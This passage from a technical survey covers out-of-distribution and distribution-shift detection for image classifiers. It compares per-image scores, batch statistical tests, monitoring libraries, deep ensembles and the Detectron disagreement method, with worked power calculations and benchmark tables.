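ASH sets the weaker activations in a late layer to zero, rescales the others and then computes the energy score. It was the best of these detectors on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour distance was best for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark.

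Every score did worse on near-OOD than on far-OOD images, and the gap was much larger on ImageNet-1K. The oldest score was still competitive on near-OOD images, where ASH beat it by only two points. Changing how the classifier was trained helped more. With AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted images, ASH reached 82.2% on near-OOD images.

How well a method works also depends on the type of network. ASH performed much worse on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, while the relative Mahalanobis distance performed better on them than on ResNets.

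Newer classifiers have improved the results considerably. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The table shows results for EVA02-L, a large transformer, on the same five OOD collections that OpenOOD pairs with ImageNet-1K. It gives the share of foreign images that the best detector misses when it accepts 95% of ImageNet images:

| OOD images | Group in OpenOOD | Missed | Best detector |
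|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | far | 1.2% | ViM |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% | ViM |

Mahalanobis++ scales the features to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance, which turns one of the weakest scores on ImageNet into one of the strongest. Textures, a far-OOD set, is now harder than NINCO, a near-OOD set, so the near/far split no longer matches difficulty for this classifier. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the test results to pick the best detector for each set, so an analyst who has to choose in advance should expect to miss more OOD examples.

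They also built a harder set from 655 images in ImageNet's validation data that show none of its 1,000 classes. Annotators had mistakenly given each image an ImageNet label, for example calling a Denison barb, a fish, an electric ray. Since these images went through the same collection process as the others, a detector cannot rely on differences in style. The lowest miss rate for any of the eight classifiers was 64.4%, from the relative version of Mahalanobis++. These images had misled human annotators, so they are probably harder than most foreign inputs in practice.

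### Which score suits which network

Benchmarks disagree partly because they test detectors on different classifiers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained, and no detector was best for all of them.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict which scores suit a given network and shift. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The source data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The six OOD datasets contained scenes, house numbers and textures.

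They measured how far each OOD dataset lies from the source in four ways, using CLIP embeddings of the images. Two measures compared the overall distributions of embeddings, a third compared each class's images with the nearest class average in the source, and a fourth compared the images with the names of the source classes. A clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far. The grouping depends on the source. For example, house numbers are mid for CIFAR but far for Tiny ImageNet. None of the six datasets belongs to a near-OOD group in OpenOOD, so "near" here means only the nearest of the six.

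For each setting, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores and identified the group that was statistically indistinguishable from the winner:

| Shift | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, maximum logit | no single family |
| Mid | energy, angle to class means, distance to decision boundary | error in reconstructing the features |
| Far | angle to class means, distance to decision boundary | residual scores, including ViM |

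Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to neural collapse, in which a classifier's features gather tightly around their class means and its last-layer weights align with those means. VGG-13 showed strong collapse, which suits scores that use class means and boundaries. The transformer showed little, and scores based on residuals and reconstruction did better. These are correlations, and they have not tested whether changing the degree of collapse changes the ranking of the scores. One of their six datasets, LSUN-resize, is among those that OpenOOD excludes because of visible processing artefacts.

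They then used eight measures of collapse to predict a shortlist of good scores for a ResNet-18, after learning the relation from VGG-13 networks. The table shows how far the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22, in units of their error measure:

| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single fixed score | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
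| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlists contained about eight scores each. Random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of the improvement, because the measure counts only the best score on each list. An analyst without labelled OOD data would not know which score is best. On 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

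Scores can also be combined. Averaging the raw scores doesn't work well because their scales and distributions differ. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) uses source data to convert each score to a p-value, then combines the p-values with a correction for the correlation between scores of the same input. This is meant to limit the damage when one score fails completely. If most scores miss a shift, though, combining them can dilute the one that detects it.

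### What vision-language models changed

CLIP and similar models can classify images without training on the task. The user supplies the class names, and the model compares the image's embedding with the embedding of each name. If s(x, t) is the cosine similarity between image x and name t, then s(x, t)/τ replaces the logit, and the usual output scores apply. The constant τ is typically 0.01, so small differences in similarity have a large effect.

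This also changes what counts as out-of-distribution. A model trained on a vast collection of captioned images has probably seen most of the classes in an OOD benchmark, so the term here means outside the user's list of class names. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai et al. describe significant changes in the task's definition, settings and benchmarks.

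The user can also name things that are not on the list. NegLabel, a method from 2024, adds thousands of such negative labels and scores an image by

(sum over class names) / (sum over class names + sum over negative labels)

where each sum adds up exp(s(x, t)/τ). Suppose a photograph of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.26 to the next-closest class name. With only these two names, the maximum softmax probability is 0.98, and the image looks ordinary. If the negative labels include "Denison barb", with a similarity of 0.32, the NegLabel score is 0.12.

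*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a method of this kind on OpenOOD and reports lower AUROC on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images. With ImageNet-1K as the source, AUROC is 84% on NINCO (near-OOD) and 97% on Textures (far-OOD). With CIFAR-10 as the source, it is 92% on CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) and 100% on MNIST (far-OOD).

On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet images, the choice of negative labels mattered more than the choice of output score. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several vocabularies on eight vision-language models. These are the average shares of foreign images missed when the detector accepts 95% of ImageNet images:

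| Negative labels | Missed |
|---|---|
| None (best output score) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike any class name | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the classes, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the foreign objects | 13.8% |

Without negative labels, even the best vision-language model missed 71.8%, more than the best conventional classifier. With the correct names as negative labels, one model missed only 6%, so its embeddings separate these images from the known classes. In practice nobody knows the names in advance, and the lowest miss rate with a vocabulary that a user could build was 51.2%. The dictionary words helped little on these images because NegLabel selects words that are far from every class name, and most of the foreign objects closely resemble a known class. On NINCO, combining both vocabularies worked better than either alone.

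## Turning single-example scores into a batch test

A score that separates single images poorly can still separate batches well, because a batch combines weak but consistent evidence from many examples. To turn a per-example detector into a batch test, the analyst computes its score for every example in the batch and in the reference sample, then compares the two sets of scores. Because each example is reduced to one number, a single test replaces hundreds of tests on separate dimensions, and no Bonferroni correction is needed.

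Like a test on any other representation, this test misses shifts that leave the distribution of scores unchanged. For example, if the detector's scores have the same distribution for cats and dogs, the test won't detect a rise in the share of cats from 50% to 70%.

### Mean, largest gap or number of alarms

The analyst can compare the means of the two lists, run a KS test on them, or count how many batch scores lie beyond a high threshold. A simple model shows how much depends on this choice. Let high scores mark unusual inputs, let source scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and let new inputs score d higher on average. If b is the affected share, the scores in the batch follow

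(1 − b) N(0, 1) + b N(d, 1)

Assume also that the reference sample is so large that its own random variation doesn't matter.

With d = 1, a threshold that flags 5% of source inputs catches only 26% of new ones. The mean of n scores rises by b × d and has a standard error of about 1/√n, so a one-sided test at the 5% level reaches 80% power when

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / (b d))²

This gives seven examples if the whole batch has shifted and about 620 if a tenth of it has, or 640 allowing for the slightly larger spread of a mixed batch.

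The results differ when the new inputs are rare and extreme. Let d = 5 and b = 0.01, so that a batch of 1,000 contains about ten foreign inputs. The KS test raises an alarm only if the gap reaches about 0.043, but 1% of the batch can move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01, so the test raises an alarm little more often than it would with no shift. The mean score rises by 1.6 standard errors, which gives a test on the mean 48% power. A per-example threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% catches 97% of the foreign inputs.

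The number of those alarms is itself a strong batch test. An unchanged batch of 1,000 produces one alarm on average and the shifted batch produces 10.7. A test that reports a shift at four alarms or more has a false-alarm rate of 1.9% and a power of over 99%. The table compares the power of the mean and the counts on 1,000 examples:

| Statistic | d = 1, b = 10% | d = 5, b = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 93% | 48% |
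| Alarms at a 5% threshold | 85% | 34% |
| Alarms at a 0.1% threshold | 29% | 99% |

The choice of statistic therefore matters as much as whether we judge single examples or batches. For the second shift, the best test in the table is a batch test built from a detector's alarms, but someone who tried only the mean and the KS test might wrongly conclude that batch tests are unsuited to rare foreign inputs.

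A threshold of 0.1% is hard to set with a small reference sample, because only one in 1,000 reference scores should exceed it. With 1,000 examples in both the reference sample and the batch, the analyst can instead pool the scores and report a shift if the five highest all come from the batch. If the data have not changed, this happens with probability of about (1/2)⁵, or 3%, whatever the distribution of the scores. For the shift with d = 5, the test still has about 97% power.

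Counting alarms also points to the examples responsible, which a mean or a KS statistic does not. At the 0.1% threshold, about nine in ten alarms in the shifted batch would be foreign inputs. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) formalizes this selection using rank-based p-values and a limit on the false discovery rate.

### Scanning all thresholds

An analyst who doesn't know d or b can't know the best threshold either. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, study the same mixture and review a test that tries every threshold. It extends a proposal by the statistician John Tukey, which compares the number of alarms with the number expected by chance. For a threshold that a share a of source inputs exceeds, the statistic is

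HC(a) = √n × (share of the batch above the threshold − a) / √(a(1 − a))

In Tukey's example, a scientist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average, so HC(0.05) is −0.43. Higher criticism computes HC(a) for every a up to a limit, often one half, and uses the largest value.

For the shift with d = 5, HC(a) averages 1.4 at a = 5% and 9.7 at a = 0.1%. In Donoho and Jin's simulations with 1,000 examples, the threshold for the maximum of HC(a) at a 5% false-alarm rate is 4.8, or 3.2 if the test ignores p-values below 1/n, whose contributions are erratic. Either version would normally detect the d = 5 shift. For the shift with d = 1, the expected value of HC(a) peaks at only about 3.1, so the mean is the better choice there.

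*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* proves that, for large samples, higher criticism detects sparse normal mixtures whenever any test can. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends this result to many non-normal distributions. The theory assumes exact p-values, but ranking a score among 1,000 reference scores cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

### Combining fourteen scores

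The analyst also has to choose a score, or combine several as Dadalto and colleagues do. They used 14, including the maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and ViM. Quantile normalisation gives each score a p-value, pᵢ, which is the share of source images that look at least as unusual under score i. Fisher's method then combines the p-values as

F = −2 × (sum over i of log pᵢ)

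One very small p-value can greatly increase F. If all 14 p-values are 0.5, F is 19.4, and lowering one of them to 0.001 raises F to 31.8.

If the scores were independent, F would follow a chi-squared distribution with 28 degrees of freedom on source data. Scores of the same image tend to agree, though, which makes F vary more. Brown's correction therefore uses a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, multiplied by a constant c:

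c = variance of F / (2 × mean of F), k = 2 × (mean of F)² / variance of F

If all 14 scores are identical, c is 14 and k is 2, so they count as a single test. The correction changes the threshold but not the order of the images, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

To judge a batch, Dadalto and colleagues compute F for each image and run a KS test against 1,000 source images. Their benchmark uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and batches of only three images, all from the new distribution. OpenImage-O supplies new classes, and ImageNet-R shows known classes in new styles such as cartoons and origami. The table gives AUROC in per cent. In the two right-hand columns, it measures how well the method separates shifted batches from source batches:

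| Score | One image, new classes | Three images, new classes | Three images, new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher combination | 93.0 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
| Largest cosine similarity | 92.2 | 95.5 | 92.2 |
| ViM | 90.3 | 95.4 | 92.2 |
| Energy | 88.7 | 93.4 | 91.9 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.1 | 89.0 | 83.6 |
| Smallest of the 14 p-values | 91.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 73.9 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
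| Size of gradients | 84.4 | 67.4 | 49.7 |

The combination performed best on both shifts, but its lead on new classes was within random variation. With eight images per batch, it perfectly separated batches of new classes from source batches.

For two of the scores, three images gave a lower AUROC than one. More images can't contain less information, so the likely cause is the KS test, which is two-sided and so also flags three unusually ordinary images. Averaging the scores would probably have worked better for such small batches. If the maximum softmax probability were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, averaging over three images would raise a single-image AUROC of 84.1% to about 96%, compared with 89.0% for the KS test.

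Combining the scores protected against choosing a bad one. Averaged over eight collections of foreign images, the Mahalanobis distance was the worst single-image score on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 69.6%, and the best on a large vision transformer, with 96.8%. The combination reached 89.8% on the ResNet-50 and 96.1% on the transformer. Combining only the best four scores raised the ResNet-50 result to 91.4%, but Dadalto and colleagues needed labelled foreign images to find those four. In *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (2024), which tests whether questions fit a retrieval system's documents, Fisher's method did not beat the best single score on any of seven datasets, though it usually came close.

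Dadalto and colleagues also monitored streams in which one of 19 kinds of image corruption steadily worsened. They averaged F over a sliding window of 64 images, and this average had a correlation of 0.96 with the classifier's hidden accuracy. The maximum softmax probability did equally well, and even the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.81. Since the corruption only increased, any score that responds to it would correlate highly with accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that F distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones.

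### Counting at ten thresholds

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, built a batch test from selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage. A drop in coverage means that the batch contains fewer confident predictions than source data would. The method works as follows:

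1. Compute a confidence score for each source image, equal to 1 minus the entropy of the softmax outputs.
2. Choose ten target coverages between 10% and just under 100%, and find the threshold that gives each one.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the true coverage at each threshold, with at most a 1% chance of error.
4. Measure the batch's coverage at the same thresholds, and average the amounts by which it falls short of the bounds.
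5. Use a t-test to decide whether the average shortfall is greater than zero.

This amounts to counting alarms at ten thresholds, most of them far less strict than the 5% or 0.1% used above.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues took 49,000 ImageNet validation images as the source and shifted the other 1,000 with noise, rotation, zoom or adversarial changes, or replaced them with unusual natural images. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-50, averaged over these shifts:

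| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 78 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| KS on 1,000 softmax outputs | 61 | 87 | 89 | 100 |
| MMD on embeddings | 75 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| Mean entropy (t-test) | 64 | 74 | 80 | 90 |

The coverage test had its clearest advantage with batches of about 50 images. On a small vision transformer it reached 89% with only ten.

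The last row matters most because mean entropy and coverage use the same score for each image. With 50 images from ImageNet-O, a set of natural images from new classes, mean entropy had an AUROC of 41%, worse than guessing, while coverage had 99%. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet-O images, coverage did not fall at the threshold that 90% of source images exceed, and it fell most at the threshold that 40% exceed. Very confident predictions had thus become rarer, but very unsure ones had not become more common, a change that a mean can easily miss.

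Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that per-example scores do not offer an effective solution for batches, but their results support the narrower claim that the mean of a confidence score often misses shifts. They did not run a KS test on the entropy alone, so it is unclear how much of the coverage test's lead over KS comes from using one score instead of 1,000 softmax outputs.

The test also needs little computation and memory, because after the initial fit it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds. With a simulated source of one million images and batches of ten, a decision took 0.47 milliseconds, compared with 95 seconds for KS on the softmax outputs. However, the KS test could be much faster with fewer reference images, and it would lose little precision. For batches of ten, the standard error of a difference in means is only 0.5% larger with 1,000 reference images than with a million.

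The test's p-values need more caution than its AUROC. The bounds apply to the expected coverage on source data, so a small batch can easily fall below them by chance. At 50% coverage, the standard error for a batch of 50 images is seven percentage points, so a batch with no shift falls below the bound almost half the time. The t-test also treats the ten results for each image as independent. It is safer to set the threshold empirically on source batches, as Ginsberg and colleagues did.

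### Giving more weight to the unusual end

The coverage test detects only a loss of confidence. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) presents D-SOS (dataset shift with outlier scores), which is also one-sided but works with any score for which higher values are worse. It is designed to reduce alarms about changes that don't matter. Its null hypothesis is that the batch is not substantively worse than the reference sample, so a batch of unusually ordinary inputs should not trigger an alarm.

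For each threshold s, the contamination rate C(s) is the share of a sample that scores above s. *System and method for detecting data drift*, a patent text, gives the statistic as an integral over thresholds:

T = ∫ C_batch(s) w(s) f_ref(s) ds

Here f_ref is the density of the reference scores. The published code, *wauc statistic*, sets the weight w(s) to (1 − C(s))². If C(s) refers to the reference sample, a threshold that 90% of reference examples exceed has a weight of 0.01, and one that 5% exceed has 0.90.

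The integral T is one third of the batch average of u³, where u is the share of reference scores below a batch example's score. T is 1/12 on average when the distribution has not shifted, and 1/3 when every batch example scores above every reference example.

This formula also shows which shifts D-SOS suits. In the mixture model with 1,000 examples, its power is 95% for d = 1 and b = 10%, slightly better than the mean, but only 22% for d = 5 and b = 1%. D-SOS gives weight to the unusual end of the scale, but it is poor at detecting a handful of extreme inputs because u cannot exceed 1. An example five standard deviations out therefore counts hardly more than one at two standard deviations.

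*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) raises two other objections to D-SOS. D-SOS measures harm by outlier scores instead of by a loss such as the drop in accuracy, and it suits a single test at a fixed time, not continuous monitoring.

Like other batch tests, D-SOS requires a reference sample held out from training, according to its software manual, R-universe's *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*. Tests on scores can also become invalid if the model keeps adapting after deployment. In simulations from *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) where the data never changed, a valid monitor would raise a false alarm in at most three of 60 runs on average. The monitor tested raised false alarms in all 60 runs when it kept re-estimating the scale of the scores, and in one run when the scale stayed fixed.

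### Aerial photographs and three monitoring libraries

Published software offers both kinds of detector. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tests three open-source libraries on aerial photographs. The intended application is a drone on a search-and-rescue mission, where a late warning may be useless.

They trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on RESISC45, a set of aerial scenes, and used two independently collected sets, AID and UC Merced, as targets. They kept only the classes that source and target share, so the shift comes from differences in places, sensors and image quality, not from new classes. The shift was harmful for all three networks. On UC Merced, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for the ResNet-18, from 98.4% to 88.2% for the ResNet-50 and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the transformer.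 On AID, the losses ranged from 4.6 to 9.3 percentage points.

For the batch tests, Almansour and Tonguz took the features just before the last layer and divided the target images into windows of 16, 32 and 64. They used four tests from the Alibi-Detect library: KS, MMD, a test that estimates the difference between two densities, and the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions. They also used KS and the Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances from NannyML.

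Detection rates generally rose with window size. For the ResNet-18 on UC Merced, the Cramér–von Mises test had consistently high rates even with 16 images, while the Hellinger distance had low rates in small windows and higher rates in larger ones. The ranking of the tests changed with the network and the target dataset, so the study doesn't identify one test that is safe to use for every drone.

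The libraries also use different alarm rules. According to Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja (2024), in *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action*, Alibi-Detect uses statistical tests at the 5% level, whereas NannyML by default raises an alarm when a distance is more than three standard deviations from its reference average. For a single normally distributed quantity, NannyML's rule gives a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. If a monitor applied it to 512 such features, all independent, and raised an alarm when any of them exceeded the threshold, the false-alarm rate would be 75%. Detection rates can be compared fairly only if the false-alarm rates match.

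Müller and colleagues warn that libraries may differ in how their KS tests prepare the data, compute the statistic and set the significance level. Almansour and Tonguz found that KS ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML. Of the batch methods, MMD and the density test had the lowest processing times, even though MMD requires far more arithmetic than KS, because only those two ran on a graphics processor.

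These times don't include feature extraction or the wait for a full window. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs 16 seconds to fill the smallest window, and that wait may matter far more than the speed of the test.

The third library, PyTorch-OOD, scores each image as it arrives. These are the results for the ResNet-18 on UC Merced:

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 | Milliseconds per image |
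|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.4% | 83.0% | 0.25 |
| Maximum logit | 72.6% | 83.4% | 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis | 77.3% | 85.4% | 3.71 |
| NCI (based on neural collapse) | 72.6% | 88.0% | 0.67 |
| ReAct (limits large activations) | 73.2% | 83.9% | 0.69 |
| ASH | 71.3% | 84.5% | 0.99 |

Almansour and Tonguz conclude that batch methods generally detect shift better but take longer, while per-image methods are fast but only modestly accurate. However, they tested the batch methods on at least 16 images at a time and the per-image methods on one, without pooling the per-image scores. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC of 77.3% would mean that the average scores for shifted and unshifted images were 1.06 standard deviations apart (d = 1.06). Averaging the Mahalanobis distance over 16 images would then detect the shift more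 than 99% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, and averaging the maximum softmax probability would detect it about 96% of the time. Scoring the 16 images would take 59 milliseconds with the Mahalanobis distance and 4 with the maximum softmax probability. The actual detection rates could be lower because the real scores don't fit this model perfectly. For the Mahalanobis distance, it predicts an FPR@95 of 72%, but the observed value is 85%.

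## Ensembles and trained disagreement

Most of the detectors described so far compute their scores from one trained model, whereas a disagreement detector compares the predictions of several. Models that agree on source data may disagree on unfamiliar inputs, because the training data do not determine what they predict there.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) traces several monitoring methods to the observation that independently trained models often agree on source examples and disagree on out-of-distribution ones.

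An ensemble can score a single example in two ways. The simpler is whether all the networks predict the same class. The other is the entropy of their averaged class probabilities. Suppose three of five networks give "cat" a probability of 99% and the other two give it 1%, with "dog" as the only alternative. Each network's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.06. But the average probability of "cat" is 60%, which gives an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69.

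Both scores also work for batches. Ginsberg and colleagues calculated the share of examples on which the networks did not all agree and compared it with the share in the reference sample using a binomial test. They compared the entropies using a KS test.

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared many ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. According to Ginsberg and colleagues, deep ensembles generally did best, but every method's estimates got worse as covariate shift increased. Later experiments with single classifiers show a similar pattern. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) used classifiers' average confidence, recalibrated on source data, to predict their accuracy on shifted images. For most of the training methods they tried, the prediction was too high in 88% of cases, by 12 percentage points on average.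 The overestimate tended to grow as the true accuracy fell.

Poor estimates of accuracy can still be good enough to detect shift. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and average confidence falls only from 90% to 85%, confidence overestimates accuracy by 15 points. But if the standard deviation of confidence across examples is 15 points, about 56 examples are enough to detect the five-point drop with 80% power.

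A more serious weakness is that the networks in an ensemble differ only by chance. If all five have learned to rely on the same feature, such as the colour of a stain, they will agree even where that feature leads to wrong predictions.

### PQ learning

Detectron, the method of Ginsberg and colleagues, trains for disagreement instead of leaving it to chance. It builds on PQ learning, a theory that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020, in which P and Q stand for the source and target distributions. The theory concerns selective classifiers, which can reject an input instead of labelling it. A learning method succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

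(share of source inputs rejected) + (share of target inputs accepted but labelled wrongly) ≤ ε

and it must do so for every pair of distributions. A classifier that rejects everything fails because of the first term, and one that accepts everything can fail because of the second.

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Fit a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
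2. Find another classifier of the same type that contradicts h on as many batch examples as possible. A single contradiction on the training data costs more than disputing the whole batch gains.
3. Reject every input on which the two differ, and repeat step 2 on the remaining examples.
4. Stop when no classifier can dispute more than a share ε of the batch.

The argument assumes that the true labelling rule is itself a classifier of this type. This rule agrees with h on all the training data. If h were wrong on accepted examples making up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on those examples, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The source rejection rate stays low because classifiers that agree on enough training data rarely differ on new source data.

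Ginsberg and colleagues list several obstacles to using Rejectron in practice. It handles only two classes, assumes noiseless labels and a perfect optimiser, and has no safeguard against overfitting. To penalise contradictions on the training data heavily enough, it also copies each of the n training examples n times, which turns CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 2.5 billion.

### How Detectron works

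Detectron keeps the idea of repeated disputes but uses ordinary training:

1. Record the class that the deployed classifier f predicts for each example in the batch.
2. Train a new classifier g of the same type to predict the correct labels on the original training data and to contradict f on the batch. A network can start from f's weights.
3. Stop after a fixed amount of training, or earlier if g's accuracy on held-out source data falls more than five percentage points below f's.
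4. Remove the batch examples on which g contradicts f, and train another classifier to dispute the rest. Train up to five in all.
5. Compute the disagreement rate, the share of the batch that at least one new classifier disputes.
6. Repeat the whole procedure on 100 source batches of the same size. Report a shift if the new batch's rate is above the 95th percentile of theirs.

Removing the relabeled examples in step 4 lets each new classifier focus on those that earlier classifiers could not relabel. For example, one might learn to relabel blurred images and the next to relabel dark ones.

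With two classes, training g to contradict f just means flipping f's labels. With more classes, it is less obvious what g should predict instead. Making the ordinary cross-entropy loss as large as possible would be unstable because it has no upper limit, so a single example could dominate the training. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore introduced the disagreement cross-entropy. If g gives class c the probability g_c(x) and there are N classes, it is

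disagreement loss = −(1/(N − 1)) × (sum over all classes c except f(x) of log g_c(x))

The loss is lowest when g gives f's class no probability and divides it evenly among the others. With three classes, the loss is then 0.69, compared with 3.0 for a classifier that agrees with f at 90% confidence. Models such as decision trees may be unable to use this loss directly, so the analyst instead adds each batch example N − 1 times, once with every label except f's, and gives each copy a weight of 1/(N − 1).

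The full training objective is the ordinary loss on the training data plus the disagreement loss on the batch, with each batch example weighted by λ = 1/(batch size + 1). To see why, suppose that g earns one point for each correct training label and λ points for each batch example it disputes. Correct training labels take priority if disputing the whole batch earns less than one point, so λ times the batch size must be below one. With 50 examples, λ is 1/51 and disputing the whole batch earns 50/51 of a point. The actual loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, so training can still give up a little confidence on many source examples to dispute the batch. This is one reason for the accuracy check in step 3.

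The new classifiers should also use the same data augmentation and regularisation as f, because these affect which unfamiliar inputs a model classifies correctly. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits rotated by 0 to 80 degrees in steps of 20. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every tested angle from −5 to 85 degrees, including angles not in the training data. If f were trained this way, a shift within that range would be benign. New classifiers trained the same way should also handle those angles, which makes it harder to get them to disagree with f there.

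### What the theorem covers

Ginsberg and colleagues prove a theorem for a simpler test. Let g agree with f on the training data and disagree on a batch, and compare their answers on n new source examples and n new target examples. If the probability that g disagrees more often on the target examples is above

p* = ½ × (1 − (2n choose n) / 4ⁿ)

then the input distributions must differ. Without a shift, the two counts of disagreements have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger. The chance that the target count is larger is therefore half the chance that they are not tied. Ties are rarest when g disagrees half of the time, and this case gives p*. It is 41% for n = 10 and 46% for n = 50.

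This probability is not directly observable, so an analyst would have to test whether the disagreement rate is higher on target examples than on source examples. The test needs target examples that g was not trained on, so the analyst must split the batch. Suppose the analyst trains g on half of a batch of 20, and g disagrees with f on 5% of new source examples. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, the analyst can declare a shift only if g and f disagree on at least three of the ten held-out examples. If the true target rate is 20%, the test has only 32% power.

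Detectron avoids this loss by training g on the whole batch and measuring disagreement on the same examples. This inflates the measured rate, but the rates for the 100 source batches are inflated in the same way. If there is no shift, the new batch's rate is one more draw from the same distribution and exceeds the threshold about 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on this calibration, not on the theorem, and the calibration batches must have the same size and training settings as the new one.

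A second version of Detectron averages the class probabilities of f and the new classifiers, computes the entropy of the average for each example, and uses a KS test to compare the batch's entropies with those of source batches. It also calibrates the resulting p-value on source batches.

### Results with 10 to 50 examples

Ginsberg and colleagues compared both versions with seven baselines on CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17 and UCI Heart Disease. The table gives power at a 5% false-alarm rate, estimated from 100 batches per cell. Each group of three figures is for batches of 10, 20 and 50 examples:

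| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | UCI Heart Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD (KS on softmax outputs) | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
| Relative Mahalanobis (KS) | 5%, 3%, 4% | 16%, 40%, 89% | 11%, 36%, 66% |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23%, 40%, 74% | 10%, 11%, 13% | 2%, 0%, 32% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 13%, 32%, 64% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 15%, 51%, 98% |
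| Deep-kernel MMD | 24%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 62%, 69% | 9%, 12%, 27% |
| H-divergence | 2%, 5%, 4% | 3%, 7%, 23% | 15%, 26%, 37% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |

The gain was largest on Camelyon17. With ten patches from the new hospital, Detectron detected the shift in 97% of batches, compared with 42% for deep-kernel MMD, the best baseline. Testing for disagreement in a plain ensemble detected the shift in only 13% of batches, even with 50 patches. So independently trained networks rarely disagreed much more at the new hospital than at the old ones, although it was easy to train networks to disagree with f on the new hospital's patches.

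On CIFAR-10.1, training for disagreement made little difference to detection in the smallest batches. The ensemble's entropy detected the shift in 33% of batches of 10 and 52% of batches of 20, both within random error of Detectron's results. With 50 images, the entropy version of Detectron reached 92%, clearly above the best plain ensemble at 74%. The tests that ignore the classification task, such as the classifier test at 4%, did no better than chance. The kernel likelihood-ratio test of Santoro and Panaretos needed 1,000 images per sample to reach 82% on this shift, but Detectron has more information because it uses the labelled training data and the deployed classifier.

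Deep-kernel MMD lost power on CIFAR-10.1 as the batch grew, although a working test should gain power with more data. Ginsberg and colleagues note that earlier experiments had validated deep-kernel MMD and H-divergence only with 200 examples or more, so the comparison tests both methods on smaller batches than they were validated on.

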